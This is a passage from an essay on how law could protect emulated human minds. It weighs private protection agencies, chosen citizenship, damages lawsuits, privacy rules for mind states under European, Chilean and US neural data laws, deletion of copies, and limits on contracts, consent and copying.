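Chomanski's main alternative is a market in protection, which would work as follows:

1. Emulated minds do useful work and earn an income.
2. They spend some of it on a protection agency, a firm that guards them against abuse.
3. Agencies compete for their custom on price and quality.
4. Each agency looks for instances that a rival has failed, because they are potential customers.
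5. An instance that is unhappy with its agency moves to another.

If emulation preserves personal identity, people could also sign contracts with an agency before being scanned. Chomanski admits that someone might create emulated minds in secret, but he replies that secrecy would defeat other systems too and that a large project is hard to hide. He adds that agencies would have reason to invent ways of finding hidden laboratories, perhaps by monitoring energy use.

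The scheme does least for an instance with no income. An agency has no commercial reason to protect a damaged emulation that can't work, or one whose host pays it nothing. Charity is an unreliable substitute. Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s troubled guardianship office pursues ‘cultural reset’* (2026) reports that Colorado created a guardianship office in 2017 for people without money or family, expecting it to run on grants and donations. Lawmakers hoped for $1.7 million, but the office collected about $2,000 in its first two years. It began to function only after lawmakers gave it about $800,000 a year from court fees. Emulated minds without money would need a similar source of funding, such as a levy on hosts that pays whichever agency the instance chooses.

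Even an instance with a job might not be able to pay much. At Hanson's $100 wage and $10 running cost, it could spend up to $90 a year on protection. At an $11 wage it could spend only $1, and 1,000 instances together could raise at most $1,000. Low wages would therefore reduce both the money available for protection and the temptation to enslave. But if a host could also profit from longer hours or threats of pain, instances would still be at risk of enslavement and could afford little protection.

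A host that blocks messages could stop the market from working. The instance couldn't compare agencies, report abuse or pay a new agency, and it couldn't leave unless the host released its mind state. A contract signed before the scan would help a little, because the agency could treat a missed message as an alarm. But the agency would need legal power to enter the premises, and without a court order it might be trespassing. Chomanski's market therefore needs courts and police to enforce the right to leave, and he has already given reasons to distrust them.

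Agencies might also collude, by agreeing not to accept each other's dissatisfied clients or by taking money from hosts to ignore complaints. A host that buys cover for 10,000 instances would matter far more to an agency than any one instance. Florida provides two human parallels. Miami-Dade's inspector general found that poor oversight at a guardianship nonprofit had led to questionable sales of dozens of vulnerable people's homes, according to WLRN's *Inspector General* (2024). The Miami Herald reports that a state task force heard of a guardian who paid her friends for services and earned commissions on products she sold to her ward. On Chomanski's own account of vulnerability, extra suppliers help only if they are independent. A ban on payments from hosts would help keep agencies independent, but a regulator would have to enforce it.

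Agencies could also profit from abuse, since an instance that feels safe has less reason to pay. They might exaggerate threats or avoid acting against a notorious host because it frightens customers into subscribing. Competition would limit this only if instances could check the warnings themselves.

### Choosing a citizenship

Chomanski also suggests letting emulated minds choose their citizenship at will. Countries would compete for their taxes by offering good protection, a bargain he sums up as "no protection without taxation". This avoids one weakness of private agencies, because a state already has courts and police.

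However, if an instance became a citizen of a country with strict laws while running on a server in a country with lax ones, its new government could not simply order a search of the building that houses the server. The scheme would need treaties under which the server's country accepts the instance's choice and makes the host release its mind state. Instances would also need a way to apply for citizenship without the host's knowledge or help.

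Hosts can choose a country too, by deciding where to put their servers. Chomanski worries about a race to the bottom, in which countries define abuse more and more narrowly to attract research, and says he isn't sure how to solve it. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance*, an essay in favour of state protection, predicts that competition will erode costly protections over time unless governments penalise firms that neglect them. Countries have reason to offer protection if only instances can move, and leniency if only hosts can.

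An instance that earns nothing would pay no tax, so a government interested only in revenue would not want it. Governments could also collude, for example by agreeing to return any "stolen" mind state to the host it escaped from. An agreement on minimum protections would also restrict competition, but it would benefit instances. Governments might even profit from abuse, because a country that taxes hosts' profits earns more when hosts overwork their instances.

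### Lawsuits for a share of the damages

An emulated cat could not compare agencies or apply for citizenship, so Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of animal-like emulations and keep part of any damages. This would give people a reason to look for abuse, and the risk of being sued would discourage it.

This is the best of his three proposals for an instance without money, because the abuser pays. But investigators would neglect small cases. If it costs $50,000 to find and prove abuse, and the plaintiff keeps a quarter of the damages, even a case certain to succeed isn't worth bringing unless the award exceeds $200,000. A court might award much less for one mistreated mouse emulation. Legislators could set a minimum award for each violation or make the host pay the investigator's costs.

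Rewarding informants would also work better than an agency against a host that blocks an emulated mind's messages, because it doesn't require the victim to complain. A technician who saw the abuse could earn a reward for reporting it. The host might threaten to dismiss or sue the technician, so the law would have to protect informants. A host with no staff would be much harder to catch, and a court would need independent evidence from inside the machine.

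A host might collude with an ally, who would sue first and settle for a trivial sum so that the host could argue the matter was closed. A judge should therefore have to approve every settlement, after hearing from someone with no share in the money. Most of the damages should go into a trust for the emulation, and the court should be able to move the emulation to another host. Otherwise the plaintiff could collect the reward and leave the victim with the same host.

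Chomanski acknowledges the danger that plaintiffs would gain from abuse. If damages grow by $1,000 for each day of mistreatment, a plaintiff entitled to a quarter earns $250 a day by waiting. A dishonest plaintiff might pay a technician to hurt an emulation. The law could reduce the temptation to wait by giving plaintiffs no share of damages for harm that occurs after they have enough evidence to act, and it could make arranging abuse a crime.

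Chomanski proposes liability insurance as a remedy. An insurer that has to pay for abuse has reason to inspect hosts and charge careless ones more. But once abuse has happened, the insurer can save money by helping the host hide it, so its inspectors should have to report abuse to someone outside the company.

### Letting the public object

The republican answer to untrustworthy officials is to let citizens challenge their decisions. Officials would have to justify their actions by publicly known aims and limits, and citizens could contest a bad rule or a failure to enforce a good one. For emulated minds, that could mean publishing inspection results and allowing appeals against a decision to license a host.

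Chomanski finds this plausible but doubts that voters would do their part. A single vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to study policy closely, and many don't know even basic facts about it. He expects them to know even less about whether the government protects emulated minds, and thinks they may not care.

The doubt is reasonable, but a few auditors, reporters or campaigners can do much of the work of contesting a decision, even if most voters don't understand it. The Minnesota evaluation followed concerns from legislators and members of the public. According to the Texas Office of Court Administration, the Texas office that reviews guardianship files has now covered 249 of the state's 254 counties. The Texas State Auditor's Office checks that office in turn, so neither has to be perfect for a weakness to be found. Its report *The Guardianship Program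 at the Office of Court Administration* (2024) found that the reviewers had reported concerns to the courts as required but could improve by checking whether the courts had acted on them.

Weaknesses in guardianship oversight are harder to correct than to find. Nebraska created its public guardian in 2014 after a private guardian with more than 600 wards stole from her clients. In 2026, legislators left the office's budget unchanged even though it was refusing nearly everyone. The Florida Department of Elder Affairs' *Six-Month Follow-up to the Auditor General’s Department of Elder Affairs’ Office* (2025) shows that state inspectors were still urging managers to finish promised improvements six months after an audit of Florida's office for professional guardians. Public scrutiny might improve the rules for later instances, but it would come too late for a fast-running instance already in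 danger.

Even a well-run public guardian could be overwhelmed by the number of emulated minds. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* notes that digital minds will be cheap to copy but may not be cheap to protect, so a state that guarantees protection can handle only a limited number. Nebraska limits its public guardian to an average of 20 appointments per staff guardian. At that ratio, if a host made 1,000 impaired copies in an afternoon, the state would have to recruit 50 new guardians before the copies started running.

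## What privacy rules would a mind stored as data need?

Privacy rules for emulated minds would have to prevent unauthorized reading as well as punish it, because nobody can make a host forget what it has already read. A guardian who arrives late may still be able to stop a planned copy, but could not undo the reading. The rules would also have to cover more than the running program, because an emulation project would leave data about one person in several places.

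### Four kinds of data

Engineers would build an emulated mind from the original scan, which includes recordings of the living brain, images of its slices and the wiring map. Nobody can read a memory from such data today, but a company could keep it until somebody can. The Colorado Sun (2025) quotes Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law on brain data, asking "what can you read from it five years from now". Anyone with the right software could also use a leaked scan to build another instance of the mind, and a person can't replace their brain like a stolen password.

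The mind state contains whatever the scan captured plus everything the instance has learned since. It changes constantly, so a host that saved it every hour would have a series of snapshots showing how the person's opinions and loyalties shifted.

Records of behaviour and surroundings are more familiar, and would include the instance's messages, its work, and what it saw and heard through its virtual body. Because the host carries every signal in and out, it could record all of them, including conversations with a lawyer. Some employers already collect a crude version of these records. Jefferson Public Radio's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) describes headbands that track how alert truck drivers and miners are, and a Chinese power company that has reportedly sent workers home when sensors in their hats gave a warning.

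Derived data is anything someone makes from the scan, the mind state or the records, such as a psychological profile, a chatbot that imitates the person, or an edited version of the mind. A profile is only information, but an edited mind might be a person, and either could outlast the data it was made from.

### Why reading a mind state goes further than reading messages

People choose what to put in a message and who receives it, but a mind state also contains things they decided never to tell anyone and secrets that other people confided in them.

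Philosophers of neuroscience have mostly assumed that a person's mental activity is hard to access. Kellmeyer's *‘Neurorights’* defines mental privacy as the domain of a person's active brain processes and experiences that is exceptionally hard, if not impossible, to access from outside. An emulated mind would lose much of that natural protection because its host could question a copy without decoding anything.

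A copy can also reveal what a person would do, which no archive of messages can show reliably. Jefferson Public Radio reports a fear that managers could one day use brain data to gain an advantage in salary negotiations. Suppose an instance would work for any wage above a secret minimum between $11 and $100 a year. The host starts a copy and offers it a wage in the middle of that range. Whether the copy accepts or refuses shows which half of the range contains the minimum. The host then deletes the copy and repeats the test on that half. Seven copies are enough to find the minimum to the nearest dollar, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 possibilities and there are only 90. A suspicious copy might bluff, but the host could delete it and make the offer more convincing to the next one.

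In *Minding Rights*, Ligthart, Ienca and colleagues list four things neurotechnology might do with mental states: access them, check what people report about them, override those reports, and control them. Overriding is a particular danger to consent because a host could claim that an instance who refuses a job really wants it, and offer a reading of her mind state as proof. Courts should never let a reading replace a competent instance's own answer.

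### What European and Chilean law would cover

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights to see data about themselves, to object to some uses of it and sometimes to have it erased. It protects information about an identifiable "natural person". Its preamble excludes the dead, though member states may add their own rules, and Denmark extends protection to ten years after death. In much of the EU, the data from a destructive scan would therefore lose most of its protection as soon as the original died. The instance could hardly claim these rights itself, because a court would almost certainly take "natural person" to mean a living human.

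If the original survived the scan, she could claim that both the scan and the mind state were data about her. She, rather than the instance, would then hold the privacy rights over them, and she might be able to have the instance's mind state erased.

The people in an instance's memories could also have stronger rights than the instance. Suppose a host questions a woman's copy and saves a transcript in which she describes her husband's illness. If he is alive, the transcript contains personal data about him and he could complain to a regulator, but she could not, even though the host searched her memory.

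In 2021, Chile became the first country to amend its constitution to protect the brain. The amendment requires science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires legislators to protect brain activity and information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment, later sued Emotiv, an American company whose Insight headset records electrical signals from the scalp. Emotiv had stored his recordings on its servers. It argued that he had accepted its terms and that it used only anonymised data for research.

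In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled for Girardi. It held that buying and using a device is not consent to research, which needs separate consent that states the purpose. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to review the headset.

An emulated mind would benefit from the ruling's requirement of specific consent, but it would struggle to invoke the amendment, which protects people and their brain activity. The remedy would also need rethinking, because deleting an instance's only mind state would kill the complainant, while deleting Girardi's recordings did not harm him.

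### US neural data laws and the dead brain

By October 2026, at least six US states had enacted laws that name neural data or neural privacy. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the first four, in California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana. All four define neural data at least partly as measurements of nervous system activity. Recordings from a living brain would qualify, but images of chemically fixed tissue probably would not, because dead neurons have no activity to measure. Under these laws, a company could therefore have legal duties for an hour of brain recordings but none for a complete map of the same brain.

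The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* became law in May 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* describes Delaware's amendments, which the governor signed in September 2026. State laws leave different gaps for an emulated mind.

| State | What the law protects | Main gap for an emulated mind |
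|---|---|---|
| California | Data from measuring the activity of a consumer's nervous system, unless someone inferred it from non-neural information | A consumer must be a human resident, and the stricter rules apply only when a business uses the data to infer characteristics |
| Colorado | Biological data, including neural data, that someone uses or means to use for identification | The wording covers a body's "compositions", and so perhaps a scan, but a host would run a mind state rather than identify anyone with it |
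| Connecticut | Any information from measuring the activity of the central nervous system | A program has no central nervous system in the ordinary sense |
| Montana | Data from measuring the nervous system, or associated with the activity of neurons | The duties fall only on firms that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data |
| Delaware, from January 2027 | Neural data, and inferences that reveal sensitive facts | The law protects consumers, and its rules on profiling apply only to a "natural person" |
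| Vermont | Each individual's "mental and neural data privacy", among other rights | The act defines none of its terms and provides no remedy |

Vermont's act offers an emulated mind the best chance of protection. It protects "each individual" from unauthorised access to brain activity and from unauthorised changes to mental functions "critical to personality", which is close to what an instance would need. A state advisory council must propose definitions by 15 January 2027. If the council defines an individual as a human being, it could exclude emulated minds without having considered them.

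Even if an instance somehow counted as a resident, much of its life would be unprotected. Four more states passed general consumer privacy laws in the first half of 2026, and The National Law Review's *Adding to the Count* (2026) notes that all four cover people only in their personal, family or household lives, not at work. An instance whose host is also its employer might have no household life for these laws to cover.

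Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026) reports on a state law, signed on 30 September, that bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions or collect their neural data. The law takes effect in January 2027, carries penalties of up to $500 per violation, and has an exception for safety. An instance that the law treats as software would not be an employee, and its host could describe almost any monitoring as a safety check. In September, California's governor also vetoed a ban on selling sensitive personal data, calling it "a step too far" (Grande, *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*, 2026).

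Congress might replace some of these laws without closing the gaps. The proposed MIND Act also defines neural data by measurements of the nervous system, according to CSIS's *When Thought Becomes Data*. Another bill, the SECURE Data Act, would broadly override state consumer privacy laws. The law firm Finnegan reports that a House subcommittee held a hearing on it in June 2026.

Privacy law is moving faster on derived data. Vermont's new consumer privacy act, which is not yet in force, counts inferences and predictions about a person as personal data, and Delaware will let people see the inferences a company has drawn about them. These rules would suit a profile of an instance fairly well if the instance had rights under them. However, most state laws exempt "de-identified" data, which a company has stripped of links to a particular person. A host could remove the name from a mind state's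 file and claim the exemption, even though the mind's memories would still include its name.

### UNESCO's wider definition

In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It is not binding, though Inside Privacy suggests that regulators could cite it when enforcing existing privacy laws. According to a summary by the Canadian, German and British national commissions for UNESCO, it covers data about the structure of the nervous system as well as its activity and function. It would therefore apply to a scan of a dead brain more easily than most of the American laws would. It also covers heart rate, eye movements and other indirect data that someone could use to infer mental states, which the California and Montana laws largely leave out.

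The recommendation would apply less clearly to the instance itself, because it concerns technology that interacts with the *human* nervous system, and a host could argue that this interaction ended with the scan. Its advice on employment would still be worth copying. Workers should opt in freely and be able to opt out at any time, and employers should not collect neural data outside working hours or share it outside the business without explicit approval. The limit on hours would matter even more to an instance, because the host would also run its environment after work.

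### Does control of a likeness protect a mind?

Most American states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, face or voice. Courts sometimes extend it to other ways of evoking a person. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), a federal appeals court let the game-show presenter Vanna White sue over an advertisement showing a robot in a blonde wig and evening gown beside a letter board. The robot did not have her face, but viewers could tell it represented her.

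Laws on digital replicas apply the same idea to computer-made performances. California defines a digital replica as a highly realistic electronic representation that people can readily identify as someone's voice or visual likeness. Since 2024 the state has let the heirs of dead celebrities sue over unauthorised replicas in films and recordings. The National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026) lists digital replicas among the subjects of bills the governor signed that year.

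Likeness laws protect how a person appears to others. Suppose a host runs 1,000 unauthorised copies of a dead accountant to prepare tax returns. If clients never see or hear the copies, the heirs probably have no claim, although the host is using everything the accountant knew. A faked video of the same accountant selling software might be illegal even though it involves no emulated mind.

Someone other than the emulated mind could also own the rights to its likeness. In California, heirs can control a dead celebrity's likeness for 70 years after the death. If the celebrity's emulation advertised its own work with its own face, the heirs might be able to sue it or charge it a fee. To let emulated minds live publicly as themselves, lawmakers would need to give each instance a right to use its own name, face and voice.

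Another California law from 2024 offers a useful model for emulated minds. It makes a clause in a contract for personal or professional services unenforceable if three conditions are all met: the clause lets a digital replica do work the person would have done, it doesn't describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity, and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union negotiating for them. A rule for emulated minds could require both a specific description and independent advice.

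### Would emulated minds need new rights?

Ligthart and colleagues divide the debate over legal protection for human brains into three positions. Supporters of "neurorights" want new rights to protect the brain and mind, because the drafters of existing human rights could not have foreseen machines that monitor or alter brain activity. They also think courts would take too long to fill the gap. Other scholars agree that protection falls short but want courts to interpret existing rights to privacy, freedom of thought and mental integrity more broadly. A third group thinks existing law is sufficient, a view that Ligthart and colleagues have encountered more often in policy discussions than in academic papers.

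Kellmeyer, who takes a middle position, thinks the main problem is a shortage of ways to apply existing rights. Victory doubts that neural data is special, because heart rate, speech patterns or browsing history can reveal the same feelings, and no device can yet read a person's mind.

Victory's objection is a good one for headsets, but it mostly fails for a mind state, which can be run and questioned in a way that a browsing history can't. Still, the neurorights that legislators have written so far would not help an emulated mind much, because they protect brains. A general right to privacy or freedom of thought isn't defined in terms of neurons, so a court could extend it to an instance more easily once it accepted that an instance could hold rights.

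Lawmakers should probably adapt existing privacy law to cover emulated minds' behavioural records and profiles, but write new law for reading a mind state, because no existing privacy right was designed for a reader who can create a second person, interrogate them and then erase them. Kellmeyer's point applies to both kinds of law, because a right gives little protection to an instance that cannot discover a violation or complain about it.

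### Five candidate rules

The laws above suggest five rules. All of them are analogies from protections for humans, and no jurisdiction has adopted them for emulated minds.

1. Nobody may read a mind state, or run a copy in order to question it, without the instance's specific consent.
2. Whoever holds the data may use it only for the purposes the instance agreed to.
3. Nobody may build a profile, an imitation or an altered mind from the data without separate permission.
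4. The instance can see a log of everyone who has used its data.
5. Whoever holds an unauthorised copy must delete it.

The first rule must define reading carefully. A host's processors must handle the mind state continuously to run an instance, so a ban on all access would also prevent the host from running it. The rule should instead forbid anyone to extract information that a person or another program could interpret. It could allow an exception for urgent repairs, much as UNESCO's recommendation waives opt-in consent in life-threatening medical emergencies.

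Consent should specify who may read the mind state, which part they may examine, for what purpose and until when. Montana already has separate express consent requirements for collection, research and disclosure, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026). Under the GDPR's preamble, consent is a poor legal basis where one side has much more power than the other, as a host would. If an instance could lose computing time by refusing, its agreement should not count. A host could also test its request on unauthorised copies until it found wording they accepted, so an independent supporter should present the request.

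Purpose limits would stop a host from collecting data for a legitimate reason and then misusing it. The host could use a backup only to restore the instance after a failure, and could use a record of fatigue to shorten a shift but not to set a wage. Delaware's new law similarly requires that any use of sensitive data have consent and be reasonably necessary for the disclosed purpose. The limits should also bind anyone who buys the data, including from a bankrupt host.

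The rule on derived models has a precedent. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete photos it should not have kept and the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. A host that trained a program to predict an instance's decisions should likewise have to delete the program. The rule should apply to models that someone builds from the scan, the mind state, or systematic recordings of the instance's life. It should not cover everything anyone learns about her, because a colleague who has worked with her for years may predict her answers very well without having done anything wrong.

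The access log would be the same one a guardian needs, with a note of which part of the data someone used and why. If they started a copy of the mind, the log should also record how much time the copy experienced and what happened to it. Delaware will give consumers the right to a list of the specific third parties that received their data, instead of only the categories, but with an exception for trade secrets. A rule for emulated minds should have no such exception, because a host could easily claim that its customers or methods are secret.

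A host that moves a mind state to a hidden machine leaves no log entry for what it does there. Whether encryption could prevent the move is a technical question that privacy law can't answer. But a mandatory log would make concealment itself an offence, so an inspector could punish a host for a missing record without proving what the host had read.

### Deleting a copy that may be someone

Deletion is a standard remedy in privacy law. The GDPR includes a right to erasure, and California's new rules let consumers ask a business to delete information it collected "from or about" them. But if the data is an emulated mind, deleting it to protect one person's secrets could kill another person.

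Suppose someone steals the mind state of Ruth, the emulated engineer. If nobody has run the stolen file and Ruth is safe, deleting it takes no memories or experiences from anyone. The thief should delete it under supervision, with proof that no other copies remain. But if a fire has destroyed Ruth's own mind state and her backups, the stolen file is all that remains of her. A court should check that a safe copy exists before it orders deletion.

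If the thief has run the copy for a month, there is a second Ruth who has a month of her own memories and has done nothing wrong. Ruth has a serious complaint, because the thief has created someone who knows everything she knew at the time of the theft. But courts protect secrets by restricting what people disclose, not by killing the people who know them. The second Ruth should keep her life, and each Ruth should owe the other a duty not to reveal what they both remember.

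A copy that ran for only ten minutes is a harder case. Sandberg's idea of partial death suggests that deleting it would erase ten minutes of memory, since nearly everything else survives in Ruth. This is persuasive if Ruth and the copy are the same person, or if what matters is that someone continues with the same memories and character. But if the copy is a separate person, she loses her whole future, and Ruth's survival does little to make up for that.

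Hosts could exploit a law that let them delete any copy that had run for less than a set time. If copies that had run for less than an hour had no protection, a host could question one for 59 minutes and then delete it legally. At a thousand times human speed, that copy would have experienced about 41 days of interrogation.

If the law protects every copy that has run from deletion, a thief has an incentive to start a stolen copy at once. The law could reduce this incentive by taking the copy out of the thief's control, confiscating any profit and setting a heavier penalty for starting an unauthorised copy than for stealing a file.

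The safest default is to pause a stolen copy briefly, move it to an independent host and restart it with someone who can explain what has happened. The copy could then choose to live at full speed, run slowly or stop. It might also choose deletion, but only after independent advice and a delay. The thief should pay for its upkeep, and a levy on hosts should cover the cost when the thief has no money. Slow copies would cost so little to run that expense would rarely justify deleting them.

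The same approach would settle the conflict between an emulation and its living original. A woman who regrets being scanned should be able to have the scan deleted, along with any mind state that nobody has run. Once an instance has run, her right to erase it should end. She could still object when someone wants to read or publish the memories she shares with it.

Edited minds would be the hardest to classify. A host might remove most of an instance's memories, keep her skill at circuit design and claim that the result is only a tool. The third rule requires deleting such a tool, but deletion would kill her if she is still a person. Investigators should pause the edited mind while they find out which it is, and the host should pay for the investigation.

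## What limits should apply to work, copying and control of surroundings?

Privacy rules would restrict what a host could learn from a mind state, but would not stop the host from overworking an instance, running 1,000 copies of it or lying to it about the year. The host might also be able to show that the instance, or the original person before the scan, had agreed to all this.

### Can the original's contract bind the emulation?

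The original would probably sign a standard-form contract. JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* examines such a contract through *Upload*, an Amazon comedy series that began in 2020. Nathan, the main character, accepts the terms of the company Horizen while dying on a hospital gurney. Under those terms, his upload cannot own property, make contracts or go to court. Horizen owns whatever its uploads create, and Nathan's girlfriend, who controls the account, decides what he wears and eats. Marinotti and Lubin (2024) add in *The Law Of The Upload* that an upload's membership and payment plan determines whether the company may edit, reset or delete the upload.

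In California, unequal bargaining power alone does not make a take-it-or-leave-it contract unenforceable. The terms must also be "overly harsh" or "one-sided". JURIST concludes that Horizen's terms would survive, because courts that don't regard uploads as persons wouldn't recognise their mistreatment as harsh. This seems too pessimistic. California courts judge a contract's fairness as of when the parties made it. Nathan was a living man then, and it is hard to think of a more one-sided promise than giving up every future right. The bigger problem is finding someone to challenge the contract, since the heirs who run his estate might be profiting from it.

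Even a fair contract should not let a host force an instance to work. If the instance is a new person, the original had no power to sign away another adult's labour. If it is the same person, the contract binds it only as far as a contract could bind a human, and American law does not let people sell themselves into slavery. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that in effect made it a crime to take an advance on wages and then quit. An employer can sue for money when a worker breaks a contract, but courts generally won't order the worker back to the job. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that we respect people's choices for the sake of their freedom, which a man gives up when he sells himself.

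California also limits contracts for personal services to seven years. Warner Bros. tried to hold the actress Olivia de Havilland longer by adding the time it had suspended her, often for refusing roles. In 1944 a court ruled that the limit meant seven calendar years. The ruling would stop a host from extending a contract by pausing the instance, but a mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience 7,000 years in that time. A contract with an emulated mind should end after seven years of calendar time or experienced time, whichever comes first.

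Advance directives are a closer precedent, since they let people make decisions for a later self. England's Mental Capacity Act lets adults refuse medical treatment in advance, but the refusal takes effect only if they lose capacity, and they can withdraw it until then. It also lapses if unforeseen circumstances arise that would have changed their mind. A healthy emulated adult has capacity from the first day and lives in circumstances that nobody has experienced. English patients can use advance directives to refuse treatment but not to demand it, so the directives are a poor model for a promise to work. They are a better model for an instruction such as "never run two copies of me", which should bind the host unless the instance changes its mind.

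The original's signature should therefore authorise only the scan and a first short run, after which the instance decides for itself. Rothblatt, in IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, proposes something similar for what she calls mindclones. Experimenters would ask permission to connect small parts of the mind's empathy, identity and autonomy modules briefly, then use good results to justify longer runs, as drug companies begin with tiny doses. But an emulated brain may not divide into such modules, and a partly connected mind might suffer without being able to object. Running the whole mind briefly, with someone there to explain what has happened, seems safer.

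### Why a willing worker is not enough

Bostrom and Shulman propose that a mind able to consent should not work unless it does. This rule gives every instance a veto, but they doubt that it would reliably protect even a mind as capable as a human adult. The veto might achieve little because minds can be copied.

Suppose a company needs 1,000 bookkeepers, in an economy where an emulated mind costs $10 a year to run. The keenest candidate would take the job for $12 a year, the thousandth keenest would want $60, and the others are evenly spread between them. If each person can fill only one post, the company must offer about $60 to fill the last one, and the keener candidates will probably get about the same. But if the company can copy people, it can fill every post with a copy of the keenest candidate for $12 a year each.

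Every copy consents sincerely, so the company has obeyed the consent rule. But the other 999 candidates must now accept $12 or lose the work. In an ordinary labour market, reluctant workers improve conditions for everyone because employers eventually have to satisfy some of them. Copying removes that pressure on pay, and would also remove it on hours, holidays and privacy.

Choosing an emulated person for bookkeeping because they love it does not make them a victim. Bostrom and Shulman think that designing an AI to have specific motivations is not generally wrong, but they advise against creating minds whose lives would probably be wretched, even if those minds would be glad to exist. Their advice is relevant to emulations because a host could select people who tolerate misery unusually well.

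A host could also make an emulation willing by manipulating it. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could experiment on exact copies of a mind to find its psychological weaknesses, perfect an attack, and then use that attack on every other copy. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Whenever overseers dislike a pattern in her thinking, an automated process alters her until the pattern disappears. Emma might then say she is happy to file taxes without pay. Her new values feel authentic to her, and the company also gives her an aversion to reflecting on them.

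Bradley and Saad give four reasons to distrust Emma's consent:

- The process that produces her consent starts before she has agreed to it.
- Consent has to be informed, but her training depends on deceiving her.
- The treatment would normally be a serious harm and mainly benefits other people, so it needs much stronger evidence of consent than a routine procedure does. They compare it to giving a kidney to a stranger.
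- Her mind changes drastically during training, so agreement at one point is no guarantee of agreement later.

These objections are strong against a mind that engineers shaped through training, but weaker against a faithful emulation of one adult, who formed her values before the scan and could give real consent on her first day if nobody had altered or deceived her. The law should therefore forbid hosts from editing an instance's motives to obtain agreement, and should presume that consent given after an unauthorised edit is invalid. But a host could get around that rule by scanning someone naturally compliant.

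Sun Probe, a thought experiment by Schwitzgebel and Garza that Bradley and Saad discuss, is relevant to both selection and engineering. Sun Probe is a conscious scientific instrument whose makers gave it a deep desire to plunge into the sun and send back data. It knows how it got this desire and is delighted to have it. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if the mission were trivial enough, Sun Probe would lack self-respect, and creating it would therefore be wrong. Bradley and Saad add that making a willing servant may also be wrong if the servant has no opportunity to reflect on its values and change them. The law could test for that opportunity more easily than for self-respect, by checking whether an instance has had free time, outside opinions and a real chance to do something else. An instance that has had all three and still wants the job has a good claim to it.

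Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of a mind observe the effects of an edit and then approve or veto it. This could catch an edit that makes an instance love working overtime. As when a guardian consults a saved state, this would create another person, and someone could search for a state that gives the answer they want. An outsider should therefore choose which state to ask. The veto should apply only to deliberate edits, because otherwise an earlier self could overrule ordinary changes of mind.

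### Limits on copying

Cost would push hosts towards copying a few people many times. *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019) points out that N emulations of one person would probably cost less than emulations of N different people, because scanning a brain is likely to cost far more than copying the result. Engineers would also have only one mind to optimise.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that governments could ban attempts to simulate any living person without consent. This is a sensible minimum, but the word "living" would exclude most emulated minds if scanning still kills the original, as well as people who died before anyone thought of emulating them. In the United States, relatives can often donate a dead person's body for research, and a company might claim that this includes permission to emulate the brain. The ban should also cover the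 dead, and only the person's own written consent should lift it.

A ban of this kind covers the first instance but not later copies. Each copy should need a separate decision by the instance being copied, but that instance has a conflict of interest, because she gains at the copy's expense if she keeps the fee while the copy does the dull work. One remedy would be to draw lots after the copying to decide who takes the job and who keeps the fee. She would then have a selfish reason to refuse terms she wouldn't accept for herself. Whoever draws the job should still be free to quit.

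Bradley and Saad argue that pleasures don't erase wrongs done to the same person, and that benefits to one copy can't make up for harming another. This is their answer to a host who might claim that the copies have no complaint because they would not otherwise exist and their lives are good overall.

Caps on the number of copies are another option, but they would have to count everyone descended from a single scan. If the limit were instead ten copies per instance, three rounds of copying would produce 1,110 new people.

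But a cap would raise wages only slightly unless it was very tight. If the company with 1,000 posts could employ at most 50 instances of one person, counting the first, it would need only 20 different people. The twentieth keenest candidate would want about $13, barely more than the keenest. With a limit of two instances each, the company would need 500 people and have to pay about $36. A cap that tight would make labour scarce, and by Hanson's argument about minimum wages, that would also make stolen copies more valuable.

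A cap on the rate of copying is easier to defend, because public services need time to keep up. If copies doubled every day, one instance would become more than a billion within 30 days. Bostrom and Shulman note that governments would have to regulate digital reproduction in the short run if they wanted to maintain a universal safety net, such as a basic income.

Whoever orders a copy should also have to fund it. If running a copy at full speed costs $10 a year and an endowment earns 2 per cent a year after inflation, $500 would keep the copy running indefinitely. At a thousandth of that speed, 50 cents would be enough. A rule that required only the smaller endowment would protect copies from deletion but would hardly discourage a host from making them, since $500 would fund 1,000 slow copies. A better rule would require enough money to run each copy at full speed for several years, so that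 a copy who disliked the job could look for another, and then slowly for as long as the copy wants.

Some hosts might argue that copies are too similar to count separately. Kent considers two views that could support this argument: replication futility, which holds that running the same life again adds no value, and replication inferiority, which holds that a repeated life adds less value than a different person's life would. He finds it hard to escape the intuition that a billion identical emulations are less worth creating than a billion different people. He argues that tiny differences, such as a briefly discoloured pixel in someone's vision, shouldn't change that conclusion if it is right.

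Kent's thought experiment concerns isolated emulations that live exactly the same life. Working copies would get different tasks and meet different people, so their lives would soon differ substantially. Kent also asks which lives are worth creating, but someone who would not create a second copy may still think it wrong to kill her once she exists. There is no agreed way to measure how similar two lives are, so the law should not make a copy's rights depend on such a measure.

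### Keeping an instance's world honest

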